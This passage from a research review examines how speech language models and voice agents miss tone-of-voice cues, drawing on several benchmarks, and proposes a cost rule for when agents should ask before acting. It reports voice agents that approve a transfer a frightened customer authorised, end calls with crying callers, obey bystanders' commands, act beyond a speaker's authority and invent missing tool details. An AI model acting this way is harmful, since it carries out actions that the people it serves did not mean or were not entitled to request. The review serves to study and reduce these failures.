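For comparison, two cascades that differed only in the size of the speech recogniser had kappas of 0.93 to 0.98 on the text-sufficient tasks. Ultravox's kappa was within that range for news topics but below it for commonsense questions (0.78) and for positive or negative sentiment (0.75).

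When Ultravox and its cascade both gave a story the wrong topic, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance. For example, both put "iTunes selling Band Aid song" under business instead of science and technology. In 81% of these shared errors the transcription was correct, so the mistake came from the language model.

Synthetic voices read all these texts aloud, so the voice probably gave the models little to use beyond the words. Billa's tests of emotion and sarcasm used natural recordings from television.

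### Lower agreement on emotion and sarcasm

Agreement between Ultravox and its cascade fell to a kappa of 0.52 for emotion in dialogue from *Friends* and 0.55 for sarcasm in sitcom clips. The table shows how often each system was right.

| System | News topic (%) | Emotion (%) | Sarcasm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest cascade | 85.0 | 51.8 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.6 | 51.9 | 68.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 81.5 | 30.2 | 61.0 |
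| Ultravox | 83.3 | 39.8 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 80.5 | 43.6 | 52.8 |

Gemini's eight-point lead on sarcasm, about 56 of the 690 clips, is the strongest evidence in these results that a model used the voice. But Billa couldn't build a matching cascade for Gemini because its language model isn't available separately, so part of the lead could come from a better understanding of the words. On emotion, where the voice should also help, Gemini had no real advantage.

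Billa writes that the open models all did worse than the cascades on these two tasks, but in his own figures Phi-4-Multimodal did slightly better on sarcasm. Its lead was one point, which is only about seven clips.

Low agreement with a cascade doesn't show that a model uses the voice well, either, because a model that is close to guessing won't agree much with any other system. Qwen2-Audio's kappa for sarcasm was 0.05, but the model was right only 52.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

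Qwen2-Audio's cascade may also not have been a proper match. Billa used Qwen2-7B, but *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) describes Qwen2-Audio as built on the older Qwen-7B. If that is correct, the different language models may explain some of the disagreement.

Direct audio can be a disadvantage when the words alone are enough. When Billa added background chatter as loud as the speaker, Gemini went from 2 points ahead of the strongest cascade on sentiment to 5.6 points behind, probably because Whisper, the cascade's transcriber, was trained on a huge variety of recordings and handled noise better.

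### Removing text and pitch from inside a model

A language model processes its input in layers, each of which produces a new set of numbers. Billa used a statistical method to remove the parts of those numbers that could be used to predict the text. Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio then scored between 0% and 0.3% on every task, while removing random parts of the same size lowered Ultravox's score on news topics by only four points.

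Billa concludes that both models depend on an internal form of the text. They probably do, but the test may exaggerate how much. Guessing would score 50% on the two-option tasks, so a score near zero means the models had stopped giving usable answers. The removal also continued while the models wrote their answers, so it may have damaged their writing as well as their understanding of the speech.

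Removing pitch and loudness had a much smaller effect. Ultravox's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 53.2% on sarcasm and from 40.8% to 37.7% on emotion. Information about both pitch and loudness was still measurable in its final layers, so Ultravox seems to have made little use of information it had.

### Three ways to miss a cue

When a speech LLM takes a question for a statement, the final answer doesn't show what went wrong. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, distinguish three possible failures:

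- The cue is not perceived, because the part of the model that processes sound loses it.
- The cue is misinterpreted, because the language model receives it but represents the wrong category.
- The cue is represented but not used, because the language model represents a question and still answers "statement".

A better audio encoder, the part that turns sound into numbers for the language model, would help only with failures of perception.

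Peng and Nuchged tested four open models on recordings in which the same or nearly the same words were spoken as a question and a statement, or with different emotions. They used one collection for questions and two for emotion. They left out one of the twelve combinations of model and collection because the model had trained on those recordings.

The test of perception used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a label, such as "question", from the numbers inside a model. If a probe succeeds, those numbers contain the information. Using what the encoders pass to the language model, probes distinguished questions from statements 71% to 81% of the time, about 20 to 25 points better than probes of untrained encoders. Information about emotion also reached the language model in three of the models, but in Phi-4-Multimodal most of it was lost before that point.

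To test interpretation, Peng and Nuchged examined the language model's internal state just before it answered. They measured how strongly each layer favoured the word "question" over "statement", then used the layer that best separated questions from statements. They did the same for emotions. The score is the chance that the layer favours "question" more strongly for a random question than for a random statement, so 50% means no information. The score was between 81% and 100% in eight of the eleven combinations, which they count as a correct representation.

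They then measured how much of this reached the answer, by giving each model three kinds of input: the transcript alone, the audio, and the transcript with a written note about how the speaker sounded. The share of the possible improvement that the audio achieved is

recovery = (audio − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript)

Suppose a model identifies 20% of questions from the transcript, 40% from the audio and 90% with the note. The audio raises its score by 20 of a possible 70 points, so recovery is 29%.

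| Model | Questions | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36%, not fully used | 48%, not fully used | 24%, partly misinterpreted |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 31%, not fully used | 23%, not perceived | 16%, not perceived |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30%, not fully used | 92%, used | 43%, not fully used |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0%, not used | left out | 59%, not fully used |

In seven of the eleven combinations, the model represented the cue but didn't fully use it. In the most extreme case, DeSTA2.5-Audio's internal states separated questions from statements perfectly, but the model answered "statement" for every recording unless the written note indicated a question.

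The evidence about questions is weaker for the other three models. Their internal states contained only 0.23 to 0.41 of a possible 1 bit of information about whether a sentence was a question, so part of the shortfall may arise because the models represent this distinction weakly. The question scores also ignore statements that a model wrongly called questions, so a model could raise its recovery by answering "question" more often.

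A recovery below 100% isn't always a fault, because a note such as "this is a question" is clearer than most voices. A person would probably also do better with the note than with the voice.

### Forcing the cue into the answer

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Peng and Nuchged tested whether the internal representation could affect the answer by altering it. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for two categories, such as angry and neutral speech, and added a multiple of that difference just before the model answered. This moved the answer towards the intended category in all 18 cases. With the change, Qwen2.5-Omni identified 100% of the angry recordings in CREMA-D, up from 37%.

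They also replaced the internal state for one recording with the state from a matching recording of the opposite category. This again moved the answers in the expected direction.

These results show that the representation can influence the answer, but not that a simple adjustment would repair the model. Strong changes also changed the model's answer for some recordings from the other category, so an agent adjusted this way would recognise more questions but also start treating some orders as questions.

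### What a speech encoder keeps

Many speech LLMs use an encoder from a speech recogniser, which learned to recover words. Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026), in *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know*, tested whether such encoders also keep prosody. They had a detector find the ends of speakers' turns in telephone calls, using the encoder's output with or without 41 separate measurements of things like pitch, loudness and pauses.

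The extra measurements added 0.053 bits of information per 40-millisecond frame when the detector had only the raw sound features. They added 0.021 bits when it had the output of the encoder's first stage, because that output already contained much of the same information.

However, the encoder lost some of the detail by its final layer. Sharon and colleagues' reconstructions of the measurements typically explained 53% of the variation when they used the output of the first stage, but only 20% when they used that of the final layer. A speech LLM that takes only the final layer's output may therefore miss details that were available earlier. The study covered only the ends of turns, so it doesn't show whether the final layer loses anything an agent needs to recognise doubt or sarcasm.

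### When the words outweigh the voice

*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for speaking style. Four people had recorded the same sentences in seven styles, including sad, confused, laughing and whispering. When tested on a speaker they hadn't been trained on, probes of the encoders identified the style 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. When the researchers asked three models to describe the tone, Qwen2.5-Omni was right 54% of the time, Chroma 23% and Qwen2-Audio 20%.

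Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, even when the speaker was laughing. Qwen2.5-Omni used the sound much more and recognised 94% of the whispers, while Qwen2-Audio recognised 1%.

The gap between probes and answers is probably smaller than it appears from these numbers. The probes learned from labelled examples, while the models had to produce the right word without any. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes called sad speech "sleepy", which counted as wrong even though the answer reflected the slow, quiet voice.

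Koduru and colleagues think Qwen2.5-Omni does better because it also learned to generate speech, which requires information about how speech sounds. But Chroma generates speech too and mostly followed the words, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Giving a model the transcript as well as the audio can make it worse at recognizing the speaker's emotion. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested models on neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken with different emotions. Random guessing would have scored 12.5%. Qwen2.5-Omni identified 34% of the emotions from the audio alone but only 20% when it also had the transcript, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 35% to 42%.

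The models often answered "neutral" when the words were neutral, regardless of the tone of voice. (This is nearly the opposite of the error in sarcasm detection, where models mislabeled lively speech as sarcastic.) They also did badly on laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds, scoring between 16% and 23%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 33%.

Chen, Guo and colleagues also used sarcastic sitcom clips, in which the words express one emotion and the voice another. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the speaker's real emotion 37% of the time from the audio alone and 43% when it also had the transcript. Both scores are close to the 39% that a program would get by always choosing the most common emotion.

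### Writing the stress into the transcript

StressTest, the benchmark by Yosha and colleagues, is closer to the instructions people give agents, because the stressed word determines what the speaker means. In "I didn't take your book", stress on "your" suggests the speaker took somebody else's book, and stress on "book" suggests they took something else of yours. An actor recorded each sentence with different words stressed, and the model had to choose between two meanings.

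| System | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o, with the correct transcript and stressed words marked | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o, with a transcript and stress marks from software | 83.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with audio | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o's audio model | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni, with audio | 64.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio, with audio | 53.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used the voice, since it scored above the 50% that guessing would give. But GPT-4o did better with a transcript that marked the stress than its audio version did with the recording. This supports Peng and Nuchged's view that using the cue is often harder for these models than receiving it. It also means that a cascade can handle stress if the recogniser marks it in the transcript.

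The test makes interpreting stress easier than it would be in practice. Every sentence has a stress pattern that changes its meaning, and the model sees both possible meanings. In ordinary speech, a stress detector would also mark words that the speaker emphasised for no particular reason. When Yosha and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro which words were stressed, only 36% of the words it named actually were.

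### Training models to use the voice

Yosha and colleagues also trained Qwen2-Audio on about 17,000 synthetic recordings in which the stress changes the meaning. Its score on StressTest rose from 53.2% to 86.2%, and it reached 87.6% on a second set with four different speakers. Its speech recognition didn't get worse, partly because the researchers mixed ordinary recognition and emotion tasks into the training. The main effort went into creating and checking recordings for one cue. The work covers only English, and learning about stress may not help a model recognise a doubtful "okay".

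Fixes that require less training may not work. Koduru and colleagues tried to make speaking style stand out more by retraining only the small component that connects Qwen2-Audio's encoder to its language model, but the model's answers depended on the words as much as before.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Paralinguistic Understanding and Generation in Speech LLMs via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called PALLM to reason explicitly about the speaker's feelings and take them into account in its replies. They report improvements of 8% to 12% over ordinary training, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o's audio model on three collections of expressive speech. Labelled recordings for such training are scarce and hard to produce, and writing out the reasoning probably slows the model's spoken replies.

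In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their model, TextPro-SLM, an ordinary text transcript preceded by a summary of how the utterance sounded. Across six language benchmarks, its answers to spoken questions were on average 0.7 percentage points less accurate than the original text model's answers to written ones. The gap for Qwen2.5-Omni was 3.1 points.

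TextPro-SLM also averaged 64.8% on recognising emotion, gender, age and accent, compared with 58.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Most of that lead comes from age, where it was 20 points better, but knowing a user's age rarely helps an agent interpret an instruction. It was 6 points better on emotion and slightly worse on gender and accent.

Cui and colleagues needed only about 1,000 hours of audio to train the language model, but part of the training had to preserve the model's existing abilities. Without that part, average accuracy on the language benchmarks fell from 82.5% to 69.9%. The summary averages the voice over the whole utterance, so it seems poorly suited to showing which word was stressed or whether the pitch rose at the end. A version with several summaries spread through the text did slightly better on the voice tasks, at 65.8%.

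The model in *PROSODYLM* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) keeps much finer detail. It receives each sentence as text, followed by the length of the pauses and five measurements for every word: duration, loudness, typical pitch, pitch range and pitch slope. This could preserve the pause in "the old logs... and backups" and the rise at the end of a question. Qian and colleagues report that the model learned to recognise emotion and stress without specific training for those tasks, but it first needed training on about 30,000 hours of audiobooks.

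### The strongest voice models of late 2026

Most of these tests used open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and even the Gemini and GPT models in them are now old. The best evidence about newer systems comes from Mangla, who in September 2026 compared 23 systems against a text cascade on decisions that the voice should change. Eleven did reliably better than the cascade. That number hardly changed when he used Claude Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the cascade's text model, so a weak text model doesn't explain their success.

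The pattern therefore holds for about half of the systems, though a system that failed to beat the cascade may still make some use of the voice. The pattern also isn't disappearing steadily with each release. Mangla detected no improvement from Gemini 2.5's live audio model to Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, or from that model to Gemini 3.8 Live, and the result fell slightly overall.

Live conversation seems to make the problem worse. On multiple-choice questions that check what a model has heard, live models were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than related models that don't run live. Gemini 3.8 Live scored 21 points lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company's live voice product may therefore perform worse than the results for its best audio model suggest.

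*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) reports failures to use vocal cues in GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two Qwen3.5 Omni models. The test speech was synthetic, like most of Mangla's recordings, so some of the failures could come from voices that don't express the cue as a person would.

General conversational skill is poor evidence that a model uses the voice. In *InteractionBench* (2026), GPT-Live passed 44 of 52 checks, Gemini Live 46 and a cascade 39. But a system can usually pass some of these checks from the words alone, such as rejecting a false accusation or noticing a nonsensical question. Benchmarks such as *Hear2Act* (2026) are more relevant to agents because they test whether prosody changes what the assistant does.

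It isn't known whether the newest commercial models fail for the reason that Peng and Nuchged found in the small ones. The probes and interventions they used require access to a model's internal states, which companies don't give to users of their voice products. An outside tester can find that Gemini 3.8 Live missed a rising pitch, but can't tell whether the encoder lost the rise or the model represented the words as a question and still answered them as an order.

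## Does losing tone of voice change what an agent does?

An agent can miss a rising pitch or a hesitation and still do the right thing, because the words or the earlier conversation often suggest the same action. To show that losing tone of voice matters, a test has to keep the user's wishes the same, change only whether the user puts them into words, and score the agent's final action. *Hear2Act*, a benchmark that researchers from Amazon and two universities published in August 2026, does this for assistants that help people choose a product or service.

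### A flight that "could work"

The benchmark has 480 scenarios, ten in each of 48 fields such as travel, insurance and health care. In each scenario, a simulated user makes a request but leaves out a firm requirement, a strong preference and a weaker preference. The assistant chooses from 11 options. Eight cover every combination of these three needs being met or unmet (2 × 2 × 2). Another meets all three needs but is worse in some other respect, and two break a condition the user stated at the start. Only the best option counts as a success, so an assistant that picked at random would succeed 9% of the time.

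In the flight example, the user asks for a cheap flight but doesn't mention that it must be nonstop, or that they would like a short journey and would rather travel by day. The assistant recommends a flight that is cheap, nonstop and short, but not during the day. In one version, the user replies, "That could work, though I'd prefer to travel during the day." In the other, the user hesitantly says only, "That could work..."

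If the assistant takes the second reply as a yes, it confirms the flight and the conversation ends with the wrong one. If it asks about overnight travel instead, the user states the preference, and the assistant can look for a daytime flight. The hesitation shows that something is wrong but not what, so it is useful only to an assistant that goes on to ask. (In both versions, the user rejects in words any option that breaks the firm requirement. Only the two preferences can go unspoken.)

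### Results when the need was only audible

The researchers tested two small audio models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, with different inputs. The table gives their average success rates.

| What the model had when it chose its next step | Need only audible (%) | Need put into words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 14.3 | 52.3 |
| Audio | 15.9 | 51.7 |
| Transcript and audio | 15.1 | 49.8 |
| Transcript and an emotion label from a separate classifier | 29.0 to 32.5 | 49.0 to 50.8 |
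| Transcript and the model's own note on whether the user seemed satisfied | 39.6 | 51.1 |
| Transcript and the correct label | 40.5 | 50.0 |

When the need was evident only from the audio, adding the audio to the transcript raised success by less than one point. In a separate test, though, Qwen2.5-Omni was 85% accurate at judging from the audio whether the user considered the matter settled, compared with 92% for people.

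The models improved from 15.1% to 39.6% with a two-step process. They first listened to the reply and wrote a sentence about whether the user seemed satisfied. They then chose what to do using the transcript and that sentence, without the audio. This fits Peng and Nuchged's finding that a cue can be present inside a model without affecting its answer.

The researchers also tested five text models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. These models can't process audio, so the researchers gave them a correct written label for each reply, such as "satisfied" or "lukewarm". Their mean success rate rose from 26.9% to 63.7%, and every model improved. Claude rose from 50.3% to 79.8%, and DeepSeek rose from 13.2% to 56.2%.

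Without the labels, nearly all the failures were premature closures, in which the assistant stopped on an option that wasn't the best one. With the labels, these fell from 69.7% of conversations to 26.7%, and the models asked 4.3 questions per conversation instead of 1.8.

The labels made much less difference when users put their needs into words: they raised mean success from 66.4% to 72.7%. Most of that gain came from replies that mention a preference while accepting an option. For example, a military spouse looking for a tax adviser accepts one but adds that the family's schedules are unpredictable. After such replies, the models confirmed immediately 17% of the time without a label and 2% of the time with one.

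With only a transcript, the text models lost 39.5 percentage points when the preferences could be heard but were not put into words, and the labels restored 36.8 of those points. These figures give a rough estimate of the effect of leaving a preference unsaid.

### What wrong labels did

A label could help just by making an assistant more cautious. To check this, the researchers gave the text models wrong labels in 48 of the scenarios. The success rate was 34.8% with no label, 35.4% when every label was "resolved", and about 42.5% when the correct labels were shuffled between turns. It rose to 53.3% when every label was "unresolved" and 68.1% with the correct labels.

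A label with no information about the user's voice therefore gave more than half of the benefit (18.5 of 33.3 points). An agent working from a transcript could get some of this benefit by never treating the first "okay" as final, although real users might tire of that. The remaining 14.8 points depended on knowing which replies were hesitant.

The correct labels may also have helped in a way that a real voice wouldn't. The simulated user sounds satisfied only when an option meets all the needs, so an assistant can keep proposing options until the label turns positive. With labels, the text models learned all three needs in only 30% of conversations but found the best option in 64%. In one conversation, Kimi K2.5 picked the right security system for an Airbnb host without learning that the host wanted easy installation. Real people hesitate for reasons unrelated to the option, and they sometimes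 sound pleased with an option that doesn't meet their needs.

The other limits mostly concern realism. The speech was synthetic, and the simulated user followed fixed rules and answered every question. Both audio models are small and old by late 2026 standards.

The experiment also had no two-step control in which a model wrote its note from the transcript alone. Since a constant "unresolved" helped so much, just stopping to consider whether the user is satisfied might help too. It isn't clear how much of the rise to 39.6% came from the sound.

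### Same words, different action

Mangla's benchmark covers newer and larger systems. In its 183 scenarios, the caller's words stay the same, but a change in sound changes which tool the agent should call. In about 100 of them, the right tool depends on emotion or sarcasm. In others, it depends on a second voice or a background noise, such as a medical monitor beeping while a customer agrees to have a utility disconnected.

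When the sound of a call warranted caution, the 28 systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time. They were needlessly cautious on 12% of ordinary calls.

Of these systems, 23 could also read an exact transcript instead of hearing the audio. Comparing the two gives the most direct measure of what an agent loses without the sound. On calls that needed caution, these systems wrongly carried out the routine request 54% of the time with the transcript and about 42% with the audio. Needless caution was equally common either way. Hearing the call therefore prevented some wrong actions, but most of the errors remained.

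The four leading systems were much more likely to act on a speaker's tone when it was alarming. When they recognised panic, gasping or grief, they still did what the words asked 6% of the time, compared with 52% for quieter states such as confusion, resignation and sarcasm. Mangla chose this grouping after seeing the data, so it needs testing on new data. If the difference holds, agents may often ignore tone in ordinary instructions even when they recognise it, because a doubtful "okay" is much closer to confusion or resignation than to panic. In one scenario, a customer answers a warranty offer with a sarcastic "Oh absolutely, add that on". Thirteen of 27 systems recognised the sarcasm when asked about it, but all thirteen had started the sign-up.

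*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* describes even worse results, though from only three scenarios. Four live voice systems handled each scenario five times. They always ended the call with a crying person who insisted that nothing was wrong, and always enrolled a volunteer who agreed sarcastically. In 19 of 20 runs, they approved an $8,400 transfer that a customer authorised in a frightened voice. Three of the four systems could usually recognise these cues when asked directly.

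Telling the systems not to rely on the words alone helped with the transfers, and they escalated 15 of the 20. But with a similar instruction, they kept the line open for only one of 20 crying callers.

### Acting when nobody gave an instruction

Tone can also show that a sentence isn't an instruction to the agent. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can choose the correct tool and still be wrong to act.

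*Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) tested this with 223 recordings of people talking to themselves. The speakers planned, expressed regret, quoted someone, asked rhetorical questions or were sarcastic, and their words often included a command the agent could carry out. The correct response was always silence. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed silent 69% of the time and Qwen3-Omni 57%. The other four models did so between 1% and 31% of the time.

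The remaining responses included spoken answers as well as tool calls, so these figures overstate how often a model would have done something unwanted. Some of the evidence for self-talk is in the words themselves, as in "I should have cancelled that". Zhang and colleagues didn't run the self-talk test on transcripts, so it can't show how much the voice added.

Another test compared how models responded to the same command from the user and from a bystander, who had a different voice, sounded farther away and spoke after a short pause. Step-Audio-R1.1 chose the right tool for 96% of the user's commands but ignored only 1% of the bystander's. The best of the six models ignored 14%.

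A version of Qwen3-Omni trained on similar examples did much better with the bystander, ignoring 91% of the bystander's commands while still obeying every command the user gave from nearby. Its score on people talking to themselves rose only from 50% to 52%, and a further round of training brought it to 60%. Recognising a distant stranger seems to be easier to teach than recognising that somebody is thinking aloud.

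Agents that serve several people at once have a related problem. In *μ-Bench* (2026), four voice agents made tool calls under the wrong person's name, or beyond what the speaker had requested or had authority over. This happened at least once in 22% to 72% of conversations that involved tools. The agents often reached the right outcome anyway, so checking only the final result would have missed many of these errors.

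### Errors that begin with mishearing

Most benchmarks of voice agents are of little use for studying misreading, because they are adapted from written tasks that are clear from the words alone. When an agent does worse on the spoken version of a task, losing tone of voice is usually not the cause.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks. The agents completed 31% to 51% of them with clear audio and 26% to 38% with noise, accents and interruptions. In text, GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, completed 85%. GPT-4.1, which doesn't, completed 54%, three points more than the best voice agent with clear audio. Much of the gap between GPT-5 and the voice agents therefore reflects the strength of the models, not the change from text to speech.

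The researchers also examined 43 failed conversations on tasks that text models could do but most of the voice agents couldn't, even with clear audio. They blamed faulty reasoning for 13, transcription for 10, invented facts or actions for 6, and timeouts or unresponsiveness for 5. The other 9 were the simulated customer's fault. Agents often misheard names and e-mail addresses, even when callers spelled them out, and so couldn't verify who was calling. No category covered misread tone, which the tasks weren't designed to test.

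These voice agents date from the winter of 2025–26, and newer ones are probably better. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) reports 82% on an adaptation in which the two sides take turns and the model replies in text, but that isn't comparable with the original results.

*Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of mishearing. Volunteers read out instructions for 351 computer tasks, and the same agent worked from either the written instructions or various systems' interpretations of the recordings. It completed 61.8% of the tasks from text and between 55.4% and 59.3% from speech. The scripts spelled out every file name, so the speakers didn't need to point or use a special tone. Rewording the tasks for speech may explain some of the drop. In another part of the benchmark, the reworded text alone lowered success from 40.8% to 36.4%.

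Several other comparisons also point to misheard details:

- Laskar (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, found that models scored 1.8 to 4.8 points lower with speech on one set of tool tasks, most often because they misunderstood a value such as a name or number.
- In *SpeechGym* (2026), 42% of spoken conversations had tool errors, compared with 26% of written ones.
- In *EVA-Bench* (2026), cascades that transcribed important names and codes more accurately also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93.

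A misheard word is most likely to make an agent act wrongly when the instruction's meaning depends on it. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026) reports that the agent took the wrong action for 48% of transcripts with an error in a negation (20 of 42), 34% of those with an error in a number, and 9% of those with an error in a minor grammatical word.

### A crash on a dark road

On 25 February 2026, a Lynk & Co car hit a highway guardrail in China after its voice system switched off the headlights, according to Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). The driver had wanted to turn off the interior reading lights. A dashcam recorded the crash, and Ismail (2026) writes in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* that the occupants seemed to be talking normally afterwards.

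A company executive confirmed the error and apologised the next day. According to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026), an update now prevents the voice system from turning off the headlights while the car is moving.

*“师傅停止下雨”登上热搜背后* (Huang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, gives the command as "turn off all reading lights". None of these reports includes the car's transcript, so they don't show whether the system misheard "reading" or recognised it and chose the wrong lights. Tone of voice would hardly have helped in either case.

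The situation would have made the driver's meaning clear, because a person in the passenger seat knows that nobody wants the headlights off on a dark highway. The situation matters even more for the vaguer commands that Huang describes. Zeekr, a sister brand, said that some of its cars could switch off their exterior lights when a driver said "turn off all lights". The system could recognize every word of that command correctly and still misinterpret what the driver wanted.

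### How often does this happen?

No published field data show how often agents misread instructions because they lack the user's tone or gestures. The available records miss most such cases. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) examined what people had said when a phone assistant gave up and offered a stock reply. About 71% of the distinct utterances the researchers labelled were unintended activations, many of them background speech. But an agent that misreads an instruction usually does the wrong thing confidently instead of giving up, so the case never enters a collection like this one.

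Complaints have a similar gap, because users can't be expected to know whether an agent misheard their words or misread their meaning. The car owners' complaints Huang cites from a J.D. Power survey concern poor recognition, delays and clumsy dialogue. Counting misreadings properly would require a sample of real recordings, the transcripts, the agent's actions and the users' own accounts of what they meant.

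Mangla's results suggest how often agents go wrong when the sound of a call should change the action, but he tested only scenarios chosen because it should. Nobody has measured how common such calls are in real use. If they made up 10 in every 1,000 calls, a number invented for illustration, then at his rates agents would wrongly carry out the request in about 5.4 of those 10 when working from a transcript and 4.2 when given the audio.

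## When should an agent act, ask or confirm?

An agent will misread some instructions however well it hears, but it can avoid much of the damage by checking with the user first. Checking takes time, though, and a user who wants the kitchen light off doesn't want to answer questions about it. The agent therefore has to weigh the inconvenience of asking against the harm a mistake could do.

### A rule for asking

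Let p be the probability that the agent has misread an instruction, C the cost of the wrong action, and k the cost of asking, mostly the user's time and patience. If the agent acts at once, its mistakes cost pC on average. If it asks, and the answer always settles what the user meant, it costs the user k. So the agent should ask when

pC > k

Suppose a user's time is worth one cent a second ($36 an hour) and a question takes ten seconds, so k is $0.10. In both these invented cases, there is a 2% chance that the agent has misread the user.

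In the first example, the user says "turn that one off" and the agent has a 2% chance of switching off the wrong lamp. Fixing the mistake takes 20 seconds, or $0.20, so the expected cost of acting is 0.02 × $0.20 = $0.004, and the agent should act. Asking would be worthwhile only if the agent were more than 50% likely to be wrong, which can't happen with two lamps because it can pick the likelier one.

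In the second case, the agent is about to buy a nonrefundable $500 plane ticket. If it has a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected cost of acting is 0.02 × $500 = $10. That is a hundred times the cost of asking, so the agent should ask. It could skip the question only if its chance of being wrong were below one in 5,000.

The user's tone wouldn't change the decision in either case. It matters more for actions in between. If a mistake would cost $2, a 2% chance of misreading the user costs $0.04 on average, and the agent should act. But if the user sounds hesitant and this quadruples the odds of a misreading, the probability rises to about 7.5% and the expected cost to $0.15, so the agent should ask.

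The hardest number to estimate is p, because an agent with only a transcript can be confident and wrong. A developer could therefore ignore the agent's confidence and assume a higher p for phrases that people often use to mean different things, such as a bare "okay", or "that one" when nothing is selected.

The downside of asking varies too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that compete for one person's attention. In its case study, each agent has to find the cheapest of four suppliers that can deliver in time, but the person who delegated the task hasn't given a delivery deadline. The agent can search six documents for the deadline, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask. Unlike the simple rule, this design takes into account that one agent's question can hold up another's and that the agent might have found the answer by itself.

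### When the answer doesn't settle the matter

The rule assumes that the user's answer is always right. *CAPTURE* (2026), which concerns agents that remember their users' preferences, replaces this with a formal model in which the answer is wrong with some probability ε. An agent that simply obeys the answer then pays k for the question and εC for the mistakes that follow, so asking is worthwhile only when

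(p − ε)C > k

If an agent has a 2% chance of being wrong and people's answers to its questions are wrong 3% of the time, always following the answer raises its error rate from 2% to 3%. An agent that combines the answer with its other evidence can do at least as well as it would by relying on either alone. *CAPTURE* doesn't measure how accurate people's answers are, and says that its theorem isn't evidence about this.

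A voice agent can misread the answer to a confirmation question because the user speaks it. If the agent asks "Shall I book it?" and the user replies with a slow "okay", the agent can again miss the hesitation in the user's tone. "The seven o'clock or the eleven o'clock?" is a better question because the user has to state the choice in words. A question also can't help much if the user will knowingly give the wrong answer. The frightened customer who authorised an $8,400 transfer in an earlier test would probably have said yes again, so the bank would need a delay or a human check.

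### Matching the remedy to the misreading

Developers can give the agent more evidence, or they can give the user more chances to catch a mistake.

| Remedy | Misreadings it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Note on delivery in the transcript | wrong speech act, contrast, scope or commitment; sometimes polarity | leaves out pointing, and may be wrong |
| Audio or image passed to the model | all five kinds in principle | the model may not use it |
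| Transcript shown for correction | mainly mishearing | the words are usually right |
| Naming the object back to the user | wrong referent, and often wrong scope | the user has to be listening |
| Clarifying question | all five kinds | the agent has to suspect a problem |
| Preview or undo | all five kinds | the user has to notice in time |

Notes on how words were spoken have worked well in experiments, both for marking stressed words and for telling an assistant that a user's "could work" was lukewarm. A note such as "pitch rises at the end" is probably safer than "the user is asking a question", because it lets the model weigh the rise against the words and the user's accent. If the software does write down a conclusion, it should add how likely the conclusion is to be right. Otherwise the model can't tell how certain the conclusion is, which is also the problem with the question marks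 a speech recogniser adds.

It is more useful for an agent to show the user what it is about to do than what it heard. A transcript helps the user catch an error like "Feet down", but seldom a lost tone, because people who reread their own words tend to hear the tone they intended. In the dentist example, the user would have accepted "Cancel the other one" as a fair record of the request, but "I'm cancelling the dentist on Tuesday" would have exposed the error. The description has to distinguish the object from others it could be confused with, which "deleting that file now" doesn't do.

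A clarifying question helps only if the agent has some reason to doubt its reading of an instruction. The agent can name the object, show a preview or offer an undo even when it has no doubts, so these steps suit misreadings where the transcript looks clear.

### Do agents ask when they should?

Language models have tended to guess instead of asking what the user meant. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored assistants on whether they asked clarifying questions, and the average was 24.2%. Twelve of the older models scored under 10%, but the newest at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%, so models had been improving fast. One earlier Claude model scored 67% but did worse after almost any addition to the query, even a word limit. Voice agents might therefore ask less often if their developers tell them to keep answers short.

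In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table with separate figures for 2018 and 2019, and the model wrongly combines them instead of asking which year. The paper reports that prompting alone doesn't easily stop this kind of guessing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier tests in which ten models asked too few questions, a problem that grew as conversations went on. Agents in these tests also invented missing details for their tools.

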